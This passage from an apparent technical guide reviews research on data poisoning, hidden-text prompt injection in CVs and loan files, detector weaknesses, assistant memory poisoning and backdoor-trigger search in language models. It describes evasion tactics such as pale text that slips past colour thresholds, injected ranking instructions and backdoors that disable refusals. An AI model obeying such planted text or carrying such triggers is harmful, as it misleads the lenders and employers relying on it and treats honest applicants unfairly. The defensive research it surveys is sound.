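The small differences between the filters and the control may be chance, because each of the six figures for poisoned data is an average of 16 training runs that varied widely. Rewriting helped more, but the attack's effect remained far above the level on clean data. Without any special knowledge, both types of filter caught every poisoned record in a conventional backdoor dataset with an odd inserted word, but on the new data no filter flagged more than 6% of the records. The language-model filter without knowledge of the attack flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset but at most 1.2% of any poisoned dataset.

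Filtering by spectral signatures did no better than random removal. In GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the four models, attack success was 72% after spectral filtering and 66% after random removal for Catholicism, 65% and 59% for Stalin, 78% after either method for Reagan, and 36% after either for the United Kingdom. Activation clustering lowered the rates by 6 to 14 percentage points compared with random removal, but the attack still worked.

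However, these datasets were entirely poisoned, and a method that looks for a minority of unusual records can hardly work without a clean majority for comparison. The strength of the attack also depended on the poisoned share of the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that a backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents. An outsider who can add only a few records is therefore unlikely to succeed this way. The danger is a dataset that one party supplies or generates as a whole, such as a set of example summaries that the lender buys to adapt its document reader. In a version of the attack with a trigger, half of the data was clean, and the attack still survived both the fully informed language-model filter and the rewriting. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining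 checks on the data's origin with tests of the trained model. For a bought dataset, the first step in the lender's sequence may be more useful than any filter.

The experiment planted a preference in models trained to give short answers. It did not test whether the same approach could make a model approve loans.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks designed only to maximise a model's error with attacks also designed to keep the poisoned records inconspicuous. One of the study's four datasets contains interest rates on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. The stealthier attacks did less damage to an unprotected model, but they got past defences that work against conspicuous poisoning.

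TRIM, a defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed in 2018, fits a model, keeps the records that the model predicts best, refits the model to them and repeats. It relies on poisoned records having larger errors than clean ones. A large enough group of poisoned records can pull the fitted line towards itself, so that clean records end up further from the line and TRIM removes them. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned records when they made up about 24% of the data, even though the researchers gave it the exact number to remove. When the attack was designed mainly to avoid detection, most of the defences tested made predictions worse than using no defence.

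The same researchers propose an alternative, BayesClean, which uses Bayesian linear regression to predict a value and a variance for each record. The variance combines noise in the data with uncertainty about the model's parameters. BayesClean keeps records close to their predicted value, marks those further out for inspection and rejects the most distant, with both limits set in multiples of the standard deviation. In the tests, the researchers also rejected the records marked for inspection. Poisoned records that disagree with the clean ones increase the estimated noise and widen the limits, so the method adjusts to the data and users don't have to guess how many records are poisoned.

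BayesClean outperformed most of the other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the records were poisoned. When few records were poisoned and the attack was conspicuous, it did about as well as the others. It worked less well for neural networks and sometimes made their predictions worse. The lender's 20 invented loans are far too few for BayesClean to have a clear advantage. It would be more useful if someone had taken over an entire feed, such as all the loans from one broker.

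Thota and Nilizadeh also tested attackers who knew how their influence filter worked. The most effective attack cut the filter's recall from 90.4% to 73.8% and its precision from 89.2% to 84.6%. Both recall figures probably count only the poisoned examples that reached the filter's second stage, in which case the filter missed more poison than they suggest. That stage examines only the top fifth of examples, which never held more than 86% of the poison in the results by model and attack, so recall across all the poison couldn't have been 90.4%.

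A separate check on the trained model measures how much its summaries change when someone slightly alters a document's opening sentences. This check still caught every poisoned model in the reported results, but the margin was narrow, with an average score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5. The paper's introduction gives a lower detection rate of 95% to 98% under adaptive attack. The lender still has good reason to test the finished model as well as the data, since an attack that weakens one check may not defeat the other.

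In Thota and Nilizadeh's experiments, retraining the model from scratch without the detected examples, which they treat as the upper limit for repair, removed all of the planted behaviour in 18 minutes. Their alternative, unlearning, adjusts the finished model to reverse the effect of those examples. It removed 85% of the planted behaviour in 14 minutes, after 14 minutes of calculating influence. The lender can retrain a small scoring model quickly, so it has little reason to accept the incomplete repair. Unlearning makes more sense for a large language model, which takes several hours to retrain.

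### Labels from trusted tools

Filters that compare records with their labels are less useful if an attacker can manipulate the tool that produces the labels. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with malware detectors. Developers of these detectors often take labels from antivirus programs or from services such as VirusTotal, which combine the results of many antivirus programs. Outsiders can submit files to these services, and the resulting labels may later enter someone else's training data.

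The researchers used 13 antivirus programs to label the training data for eight detectors. The attack targeted 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs. After training on the poisoned labels, the detectors misclassified 92% of the targets on average, although only 0.06% of the training records were poisoned for each target. The detectors' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time against the best of six defences.

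In tests on VirusTotal itself, Yang and colleagues pushed altered harmless files past the thresholds that developers commonly use to label a file as malicious. They also substantially reduced the number of antivirus programs that flagged altered malware, but claim only a potential risk in that case.

A lender faces a similar problem if it labels past applications using a fraud score it buys from a vendor or a commercial document checker. Agreement among several tools gives less assurance when they rely on similar signals or share data. The lender can check a sample of labels against a different kind of evidence, such as a call to the employer or the borrower's repayment record. It should also compare recently changed labels with the older ones and note which outsiders can submit material to the tool.

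### Properties that an attack needs

Attackers can often change the features that a filter looks for, and defenders then need a new filter. Li and colleagues argue that defenders should instead look for properties that an attacker can't remove without weakening the attack. A small set of poisoned records has to change a model that also learns from a much larger clean set. The strength of the attack depends on how often its pattern occurs and whether the records that carry it push the model in the same direction. Making the pattern rarer or less consistent should therefore weaken the attack.

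TraceGuard applies this idea to images paired with text. It measures six properties of each pair, including how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and whether pairs with similar images also have similar text. It then looks for pairs that rank high on several combinations of these measures. TraceGuard gets its feature vectors from existing image and text models, so it doesn't have to train a model on the suspect data. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones.

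In the postcode example, the lender could apply this argument by counting records by postcode. The 20 invented loans had a large effect because they shared a postcode and an outcome. An attacker could hide them from the count by putting one in each of 20 similar postcodes, but each postcode's estimated repayment rate would then rise from 67% to only 71% (5 repaid out of 7), instead of to 92%. To get the full effect in all 20 postcodes, the attacker would need 400 invented loans, which would raise the lender's overall repayment rate from 80% to almost 86%.

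Tests against attackers who knew TraceGuard gave mixed support to the argument that evading detection weakens an attack. In one attack, the adapted poison cut TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any defence also fell from 87% to 8%, so the attacker escaped detection by giving up most of the effect. In another, the adapted poison cut recall to about 13% and raised the success rate after filtering from under 2% to 16%. The trade-off exists only if the filter measures something the attack needs, and in the second attack the attacker kept part of the effect without it.

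TraceGuard also missed the poison at all four tested rates below 5%. In one of the 19 set-ups, the filter removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, yet the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a follow-up, the researchers removed only the poison that TraceGuard had detected and kept all the clean pairs. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with less than 2% when they removed all the poison. An operator that reports only a filter's recall has therefore not shown that the attack stopped working, which is why the lender's sequence ends with a comparison of models.

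### The cost of removing good records

A filter that adapts to the data may remove records even when none are poisoned. On clean datasets, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the records when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from several. Removal can also make the model worse. In one fine-tuning test, TraceGuard almost eliminated the attack, but performance on clean examples fell by 14 percentage points. Li and colleagues warn that filters may remove more records from some sources than from others, which would change the make-up of the data. They also warn that a removal doesn't prove that a contributor acted maliciously.

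Small groups are especially likely to lose legitimate records, because a filter that looks for unusual records may flag people whose circumstances are uncommon. Suppose 40 of the lender's 1,000 past loans went to freelancers, of whom 30 repaid and 10 defaulted. The lender runs a spectral filter on the 800 repaid loans and removes the top 5%, or 40 records. If 10 of those belong to freelancers with irregular incomes, the filter has deleted a third of the freelancers' repaid loans but only about 4% of everyone else's. The repayment rate in the freelancers' remaining records drops from 75% to 67%. If the lender requires an estimated repayment chance of at least 70%, a model that follows those rates will refuse freelancers it would have approved before.

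The lender can look for this effect by comparing removal rates between groups and by checking which applicants get a different decision from the filtered model. It should also hold flagged records for human review instead of deleting them automatically. Later data may not correct the mistake, because the refused freelancers will never supply the missing repayment records.

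## Screening documents and other inputs at the moment of decision

A live application is harder to screen than a training set. But the lender has both the original file and the text that software extracted from it, and can find hidden text by comparing the two.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the largest test of that idea in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026). They searched 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 83,000 came from hireEZ's applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and the rest came from employers' applicant-tracking systems between July 2019 and December 2025. The study uses "prompt injection" for both instruction injection and data injection.

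### Two detectors for hidden text

The Hybrid Cascade Detector starts with four rules, which it applies to each piece of text in a PDF:

- **Font size.** The text is smaller than about 4 points.
- **Colour distance.** The text colour is within 15 units of the background colour, where black on white is 441 units apart. The distance is √(ΔR² + ΔG² + ΔB²), using the differences in red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255.
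- **Pixel variance.** The detector renders the region as an image, and the standard deviation of its brightness is below 3, so the region looks blank.
- **Ink density.** Fewer than 1.5% of the region's pixels differ from the background.

A language model then reads the excerpts the rules picked out and labels each one as an attempt at manipulation or a harmless artefact. One malicious excerpt is enough to flag the CV. Only about 2% of CVs reach this stage, so the detector uses little compute.

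Fixed thresholds are vulnerable to an attacker who adapts to them. Pale grey text with red, green and blue values of 245 is 17.3 units from white, so it passes the colour rule, although few readers would notice it. The variance rule might still catch it, depending on how much of the region the letters fill. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so an attacker can test a file against the rules before sending it.

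The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer uses a model that can read images instead of such thresholds. It turns every page into an image, extracts all the text from the file, and gives both to the model. The model lists any text it can't find on the pages and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. This can expose hiding methods that the rules don't cover, but the model sometimes overlooks details in long documents or reports that visible text is hidden.

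Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 CVs from the matching product. The researchers then checked some of the files by hand.

| Flagged by | CVs | Reviewed by hand | Confirmed as injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules and language model only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Applying those rates to all the flagged files gives each detector's precision. The rule-based detector flagged 793 CVs, of which about 683 were injected (all 517 plus 60% of 276), so its precision was 86.1%. Page comparison flagged 602, of which 558 were injected, a precision of 92.7%. Decorative text, watermark fragments and oddly formatted headers caused most of the rule-based detector's false alarms. Many of page comparison's false alarms occurred because the model labelled visible text as hidden.

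The rule-based detector took 1.35 seconds and cost $0.0001 per CV, while page comparison took 24.8 seconds and cost $0.0134. For the lender's 10,000 monthly applications, the detector would take under four hours of processing and cost about $1, and page comparison would take 69 hours and cost $134. Both would take longer and cost more on bank statements, which are longer than CVs, but the lender could probably afford to run both.

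### What the hidden text contained

Zhang and colleagues used the cheaper detector on the whole collection. It flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1% of the total. The rate was 1.19% for CVs from the matching product and 0.91% for those from employers' systems. In the employers' data, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The matching product's rate also fell, from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they tested neither explanation.

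*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article, instead describes a fast-growing trend, with numbers rising sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The accounts are compatible if that figure is a count of injected CVs, because the total number of CVs was also growing. With the rate falling from 1.5% to 1.0%, a sevenfold rise in injected CVs would require roughly ten times as many CVs overall. The count matters for staffing a review team, but a detector's precision depends on the rate.

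Data injection appeared in 90.5% of the flagged CVs in the matching product and 95.7% of those in the employers' systems. Hidden lists of skills were the most common kind. Other applicants hid invented experience, qualifications, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some of this text dates from 2019, before screening by language models was common, and probably targeted keyword searches. The researchers found none of the machine-optimised strings of odd characters that academic attacks often use.

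*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of injection on 150 pairs of jobs and candidates. An injection counted as a success if the model gave the candidate a higher rating. Hidden keywords were the least effective in 10 of the 12 model configurations. With GPT-4o Mini, they succeeded 6.6% of the time, while hidden text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements succeeded 97.5% of the time. With GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, however, even hidden keywords succeeded 82% of the time.

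The most common injection may therefore be among the weakest against a language model that reads the whole CV. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden skills work better in hiring systems that first sort a CV into fields and match keywords. The lender's pipeline resembles those systems. If the document reader copies a hidden second salary into the income field, the scoring model will use the figure without any information about where it came from.

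### General-purpose detectors

Operators can also use general detectors that look for prompt injection in any text. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained injected text. PromptGuard is a classifier trained on known attacks. PromptArmor uses a language model to check whether an input contains an injection. DataSentinel uses a model that its developers made especially sensitive to injected instructions, and treats that model's reaction as a sign of injection.

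| Detector | Injected CVs caught, of 100 | Precision | Clean CVs flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% | about 9,600 |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 58.3% | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 45.5% | 6 |

DataSentinel reached a recall of 87% by flagging nearly every file. Since 1% of the CVs were injected, picking files at random would have given a precision of 1%, slightly better than DataSentinel's.

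PromptArmor and PromptGuard produced few false positives but missed almost all the injected CVs. Both look mainly for instructions, and a hidden list of skills reads like any other. If the 100 injected CVs had the same mix as the rest of the matching product's data, only nine or ten contained an instruction. The two detectors may have caught a good share of those, so the lender could still use one as a cheap additional check for instruction injection, but it would detect almost no data injection.

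The test set also favoured the researchers' own two detectors. It counted a CV as injected only if both had flagged it and a reviewer had confirmed it, and as clean only if both had passed it, so both would have scored perfectly by construction. A CV with a plainly visible instruction would probably have counted as clean, so a general detector that correctly flagged it would have been marked wrong. The results show that general detectors miss hidden data, but they can't show how much better the specialised ones are.

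### How much the hireEZ figures can support

The reviewers checked 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both detectors had passed and found no injected text. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the 61,151 could still contain injected text, which is roughly 1,800 CVs. The two detectors together had found about 724. The rule-based detector's recall could therefore be anywhere from 27% to 94%.

Comparing the two detectors seems to give a better estimate. If they missed files independently, the number missed by both would be about 13 (166 found only by the rules, times 41 found only by page comparison, divided by the 517 found by both). But both detectors depend on the text being invisible on the page, so they are likely to miss the same files, and 13 is best treated as a minimum.

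Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector must have missed some injected CVs, but it also flagged some clean ones. The rule-based detector flagged 793 of the 62,029 CVs, more than the estimated 724 injected CVs that the two detectors found together. The 793 is a lower bound only if both detectors missed at least another 70 injected CVs, which is possible but not established.

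About a quarter of the matching product's CVs are missing from the comparison, mostly because the page comparison timed out. The timeouts occurred mainly with unusually long files, such as CVs of more than 20 pages. A lender that lets such files through unscreened gives attackers an easy way in, since anyone can make a document longer. The lender should treat a file that times out as unscreened and split it into pages, which the researchers also suggest.

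The rule-based detector flagged about 0.18% of clean CVs. If 0.1% of the lender's applications contained hidden text, the detector's precision would drop from 86% to about 34%, even at the highest recall consistent with the study.

Results from a separate tool, *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), support the general approach. The tool searches a document's extracted text for passages similar to ten typical phrases, such as a request to ignore previous instructions. For each match, it renders the part of the page where the passage should appear, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and reports any missing words. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers from a machine-learning conference, or about 0.09%. It also found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents known to contain one. However, Murray had collected many of those documents by searching the web for typical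 phrases, which made them likely to match the tool's list. The tool would ignore a hidden salary because it checks only passages that resemble the listed phrases. It took between 44 and 68 seconds per document on average.

Murray also shows that pdftotext, a common extraction program, omits text placed outside a PDF's outer boundary or in a layer that the author has switched off, but ChatGPT could still read it. If the lender screens files with one program and its language model reads them through another, the model may receive text that the detector never checked, so the detector needs exactly the text that the model will get.

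### Text that anyone can see

Comparing a page with its extracted text can't reveal an injection that the applicant prints in ordinary black type. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested sentences that would work equally well if visible. They asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. The injected text came in two versions, neither of which listed any new qualifications. One praised the candidate as exceptionally well qualified, and the other told the model to rate the candidate above all the rest, whatever the CV contained.

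When the candidates were equally experienced and only one used the injected text, the results were as follows.

| Model and text | Average places gained | Share of attempts that improved the rank |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 4.2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini, praise | 0.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction | 2.4 | 60% |

The average position among ten candidates is 5.5, so a gain of 4.2 places puts an average candidate close to the top. Each place gained also pushes an honest candidate down by one.

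In another test, half of the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. The injected instruction moved a less experienced candidate up by an average of 6.5 places in DeepSeek's ranking. If DeepSeek normally ranked the less experienced candidates in the bottom half, a candidate in eighth place would move to first or second, above people with twice the experience. Praise alone moved a less experienced candidate up three places in DeepSeek's ranking but made no difference in GPT-4o-mini's.

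The advantage shrank as more candidates used the same text. With DeepSeek, it had almost disappeared when eight of the ten used it, because they were competing for the same few places. This gives a recruiter little protection while only about 1% of applicants inject anything, since injection works best when it is rare. The lender has even less protection because it scores each applicant against a cut-off instead of ranking them, so one applicant's success needn't reduce another's chances.

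These experiments used one job advertisement and two models that are no longer at the frontier, and the effect was much larger in one model than in the other. The lender should run the same test on its own model by adding a sentence of praise to a few hundred old applications and counting how many decisions change.

In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) argues that attackers must choose between evading people and evading a detector, because hiding text from people exposes it to the detector. In his tests, every injection that escaped detection was visible to people. Attackers face this choice only if a person reads the file, so they lose nothing by using visible text against a pipeline that approves loans automatically.

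A general detector may catch a visible instruction, but flagging self-praise would also flag many honest applicants, who describe themselves favourably too. Baxi and colleagues recommend relying less on applicants' own assessments and more on structured facts with supporting evidence, and giving borderline cases extra review. In the lender's pipeline, the document reader could extract the salary, employer and dates and record where each appears in the file, so that the scoring model never receives the praise. A lie about the salary in the visible text would still get through unless it were checked against evidence from outside the file, such as a call to the employer.

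### Altered numbers and images

An attacker can sometimes change a model's decision without adding any text, by altering an income by a few hundred dollars or the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Training a model to classify them correctly is difficult, so many researchers have tried to detect them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a 2017 survey of ten detectors, found that they worked much worse than their developers had thought. Many failed even against attackers who didn't know which defence they faced.

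Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why detection helps so little. He calls a detector robust for an input, up to a distance ε, if it accepts and correctly classifies the unaltered input, and either flags or correctly classifies each altered version within ε. He proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that correctly classifies every altered version within ε/2 without the option to flag any.

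Suppose an applicant earns $30,000 and the lender should refuse the loan. A vendor's detector is robust for this applicant up to $2,000, which means that it accepts the true income, and that any income it accepts within $2,000 of the truth leads to the right decision. The applicant claims to earn $31,000, and the detector flags the claim. The new classifier then searches the incomes within $1,000 of the claim, from $30,000 to $32,000, for one that the detector accepts, and uses the decision for that income. The search always succeeds because the range includes the true income, and the decision is a refusal because every income in the range is within $2,000 of the truth.

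The same argument works for any measure of distance. The claim is within ε/2 of the truth, and the accepted value is within ε/2 of the claim, so the accepted value is within ε of the truth. For an image, the search would take impractically long, but the classifier would need no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, seems to be what limits robust classifiers, so if a detector's reported results imply a classifier more robust than any yet built, they deserve the same suspicion as a claim to have built that classifier.

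He gives an example from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A detector that is 90% robust when each pixel value can change by 8 out of 255 implies a classifier that is 90% robust to changes of 4 out of 255. The best known classifier trained without extra data was only about 79% robust to changes of that size. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best known, and later tests broke many of the 14 completely. An auditor can check a vendor's claim the same way, by halving the size of the change the detector is said to withstand and asking whether anyone has built a classifier that robust to changes of the halved size.

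The definition also limits what a detector can do for loans near the cut-off. Suppose the lender should refuse an applicant who earns $30,000 and approve another who earns $31,000 and is otherwise identical. A useful detector has to accept the second applicant's file, so the first applicant can submit the same file and get the loan. No detector that sees only the file can tell the two apart, so the lender has to verify the income with a payroll provider or a bank.

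### Video fed into identity checks

The lender's selfie check can fail in two ways. In a presentation attack, someone holds a mask, a photograph or a screen in front of the camera. In what the identity-checking industry calls an injection attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds recorded or computer-generated video directly into the software, for example with a program that imitates a webcam. A check for the edges of a mask or the glare of a screen may find nothing wrong with such a video, because it contains neither. The software also has to verify that the video came from a real camera.

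The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test and report the detection of presentation attacks. A separate European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, deals with injected video. A vendor's certificate under the ISO standard is therefore no evidence that its product can detect a deepfake sent through a virtual webcam. An auditor should ask which attacks the laboratory tried and how many times it tried each.

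### Stored memory and retrieved pages

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant notes in the stored memory of AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance and health. All the companies were real businesses, and free tools for making the buttons are available online.

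The count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. The report doesn't give the total number of links reviewed, so it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. Links that people clicked on websites but never emailed would not have appeared in that traffic.

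Microsoft recommends checking the assistant's saved memories and searching for links to AI assistants that carry prompts with words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "in future conversations". A keyword search is reasonable for finding crude attempts, but it would miss different wording. If a loan officer's assistant has saved a note that a certain broker is reliable, the note may look like the officer's own preference. The lender can avoid much of the problem by turning off memory in any model that helps decide loans, or by allowing only named staff to add to it.

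Web pages the model looks up need the same checks as uploaded documents. Murray's tool also works on web pages, where an author can hide text with a single style command. A website can show different content to different visitors, so the lender should screen the copy its model received instead of downloading the page again. Screening won't reveal a false statement in visible text, such as a salary confirmed on a website the applicant controls.

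### Blocking, cleaning and human review

A lender that finds suspicious text can block the application, remove the text and continue, or pass the file to a person. Removing the text does the least harm when the detector is wrong. If the language model receives only what a reader would see on the page, an applicant with hidden text gets the decision that the visible content warrants, and the lender doesn't have to accuse the applicant of anything. Mu and colleagues recommend keeping the original file alongside the cleaned one so that someone can later check what was removed.

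Barach's design cleans every file, whether or not the detector has flagged it, so a missed detection does less damage. It sends the detector's findings to a human reviewer separately. Cleaning can also introduce errors. Two of the three false alarms in Murray's conference papers occurred because OCR failed on non-English characters. A lender that relied on OCR alone might garble an applicant's name or misread a salary, so a person should check any important figure that differs between the OCR output and the extracted text.

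The lender can also mark the applicant's text as material to assess and tell the model to take no instructions from it. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested this separation together with explicit permission rules in CV screening. The combination reduced the success rate of instructions embedded in CVs from about 96% to below 6%, although the benefit varied between the four models tested. Barach reports that separation alone stopped every attack, but his test used 104 artificial documents and a simulated screener that searched for instructions only outside the marked section, so the test's design largely guaranteed that result. Separation does not protect against a hidden salary, because that is a claim rather than an instruction.

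Warning the model about cheating is less successful. Mu and colleagues added a rule telling the model to reject any candidate who was trying to cheat. The share of legitimate candidates it accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%, while the success rate of hidden text that changed the job's requirements barely changed, from 80.9% to 80.7%. Training the model to recognise foreign instructions worked better against that attack, but it also reduced the share of legitimate candidates accepted, to 35.9%.

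Blocking a file is hardest to justify when only one detector has flagged it. If the lender's 10,000 monthly files resembled the hireEZ CVs, the rule-based detector would flag about 128 of them, 18 wrongly, and page comparison would flag 97, seven wrongly. Both would flag the same 83 files. In the study, a sample of 100 files flagged by both detectors contained no mistakes, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. The lender could review files flagged by both detectors first and take a second look at those flagged by only one.

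Human reviewers need narrow questions. When Mu and colleagues asked three people with hiring experience to judge whether candidates suited a job, all three agreed on only 25 of 61 cases. Reviewers are likely to do better if they see the exact excerpt and its place on the page, and are asked whether a reader could see it and whether it affects anything the lender uses. Rerunning the case without the excerpt can help answer the second question.

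Even a correct detection doesn't prove that the applicant did anything wrong. In Kingery's article, Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, says that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that the templates contained hidden text. The reviewers in the hireEZ study judged intent from the text alone and never contacted an applicant. A borrower might likewise submit a form that a broker had prepared. False positives may also be more common among some groups, such as people whose names OCR misreads, and this can distort the lender's fairness figures.

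The lender should therefore record "hidden text found" separately from "suspected fraud". Software can record hidden text automatically. A person should record suspected fraud, and only after telling the applicant what was found and giving them a chance to explain it or send a clean copy, especially if the lender shares its fraud records with other lenders.

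## Testing a finished model for hidden triggers

If a lender's language model contains a backdoor, a phrase in a broker's cover letter can change the decision yet pass every check on the document, because the phrase is visible, true and otherwise harmless. To find such a trigger before anyone uses it, the lender has to examine the model, usually without its training data. Suppose the lender has bought a document reader that a supplier made by fine-tuning a public language model. The lender has the weights and knows which public model the supplier used, but it has none of the training examples. An outside auditor often has even less access.

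Microsoft distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from poisoned weights. Malicious code can run as soon as someone loads the model, so the lender should scan the files with an ordinary malware scanner before doing anything else with them. The scanner can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because they are only tables of numbers.

### Why ordinary test cases miss a trigger

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can form 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, different three-token sequences. A tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try each sequence in just one application.

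A lender can't rule out a backdoor by testing the model on real applications. If it checks the model's output on 3,000 random past applications and finds no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for applications like those. An attacker picks a phrase that honest applicants almost never write, so the backdoor adds almost nothing to the error rate until a fraudster sends 50 applications that all contain the phrase.

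The search can be easier than the number of possible sequences suggests, because many backdoors respond to part of their trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested this with a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while versions of Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

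### Searching for an input that forces an output

Trigger inversion starts from the output an attacker would want and works backwards to an input that produces it. It would work as follows on the lender's scoring model.

1. Choose the output to force, such as "approve".
2. Collect a few hundred applications that the model refuses.
3. Search for one small change that turns as many of the refusals as possible into approvals.
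4. Try the change on applications that played no part in the search.

In the third step, the program looks for the change t that minimises the average of loss(f(x + t), y) over the applications x. Here f is the model, y is the forced output, and the loss is low when the model gives y a high probability. With an image, the program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would alter the loss, then adjust the pixels to reduce it. Tokens can't change slightly, so with text the program can only use the same calculation to pick likely swaps, which it then has to test.

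If a model can only approve or refuse, the tester needs just two searches, one for triggers that cause approval and one for triggers that cause refusal. A language model can write anything, so the tester also has to guess what the attacker wanted it to write.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, a programme on backdoor detection, in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger, though it needed much more computation than inspecting the weights. Detectors built for one type of model, such as image classifiers, often failed on another. According to the report, traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many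 possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) support much of that assessment in *ToxScreen*. They trained roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors stopped the model from refusing harmful requests or made it label harmful messages as safe. Others made its tone negative, either in general or about one named person. The tester in their experiments has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger and has no training data or clean model for comparison.

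Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger. They found generic strings that got past the model's safety training without activating the backdoor. A simple method did better by inserting each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

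However, the researchers had added the true trigger to the list, and they inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The result shows that ranking can often pick out a trigger from a list that contains it. A lender could cover every single-token trigger by listing the whole vocabulary. Trying 50,000 tokens in 150 prompts each takes 7.5 million runs, or about two hours at 1,000 runs a second. Trying every pair would take about 12 years.

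The look-up also produced false leads. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is a concern even if nobody can find the trigger.

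The paper also proposes a way to filter out candidates that aren't planted triggers. It measures how strongly each candidate input and the model's parameters jointly affect the internal signal for a behaviour such as refusing. This measure fell sharply for most planted triggers but not for most of the generic strings. The paper gives the cut-off as 70% of the normal value in its methods and 80% in its results, so a tester should set a cut-off using models known to be clean before relying on it.

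Triggers with a meaning can be easier to find by accident, because related phrases may also set them off. A backdoor that the researchers attached to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of attempts. A backdoor attached to one employer might also respond to its competitors, so the lender could test groups of related names. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers of this kind systematically by working backwards from the harmful action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes another such benchmark, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoors.

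### Drawing out memorised training text

Microsoft's scanner extracts candidate triggers from the model being tested. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, with no message after them. The model then often writes out something close to its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each next token.
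2. It groups similar outputs and looks for short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer fragments and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of three simple questions, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
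4. It puts each of the ten in front of 24 other questions and measures how the answers change.

The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over the questions:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

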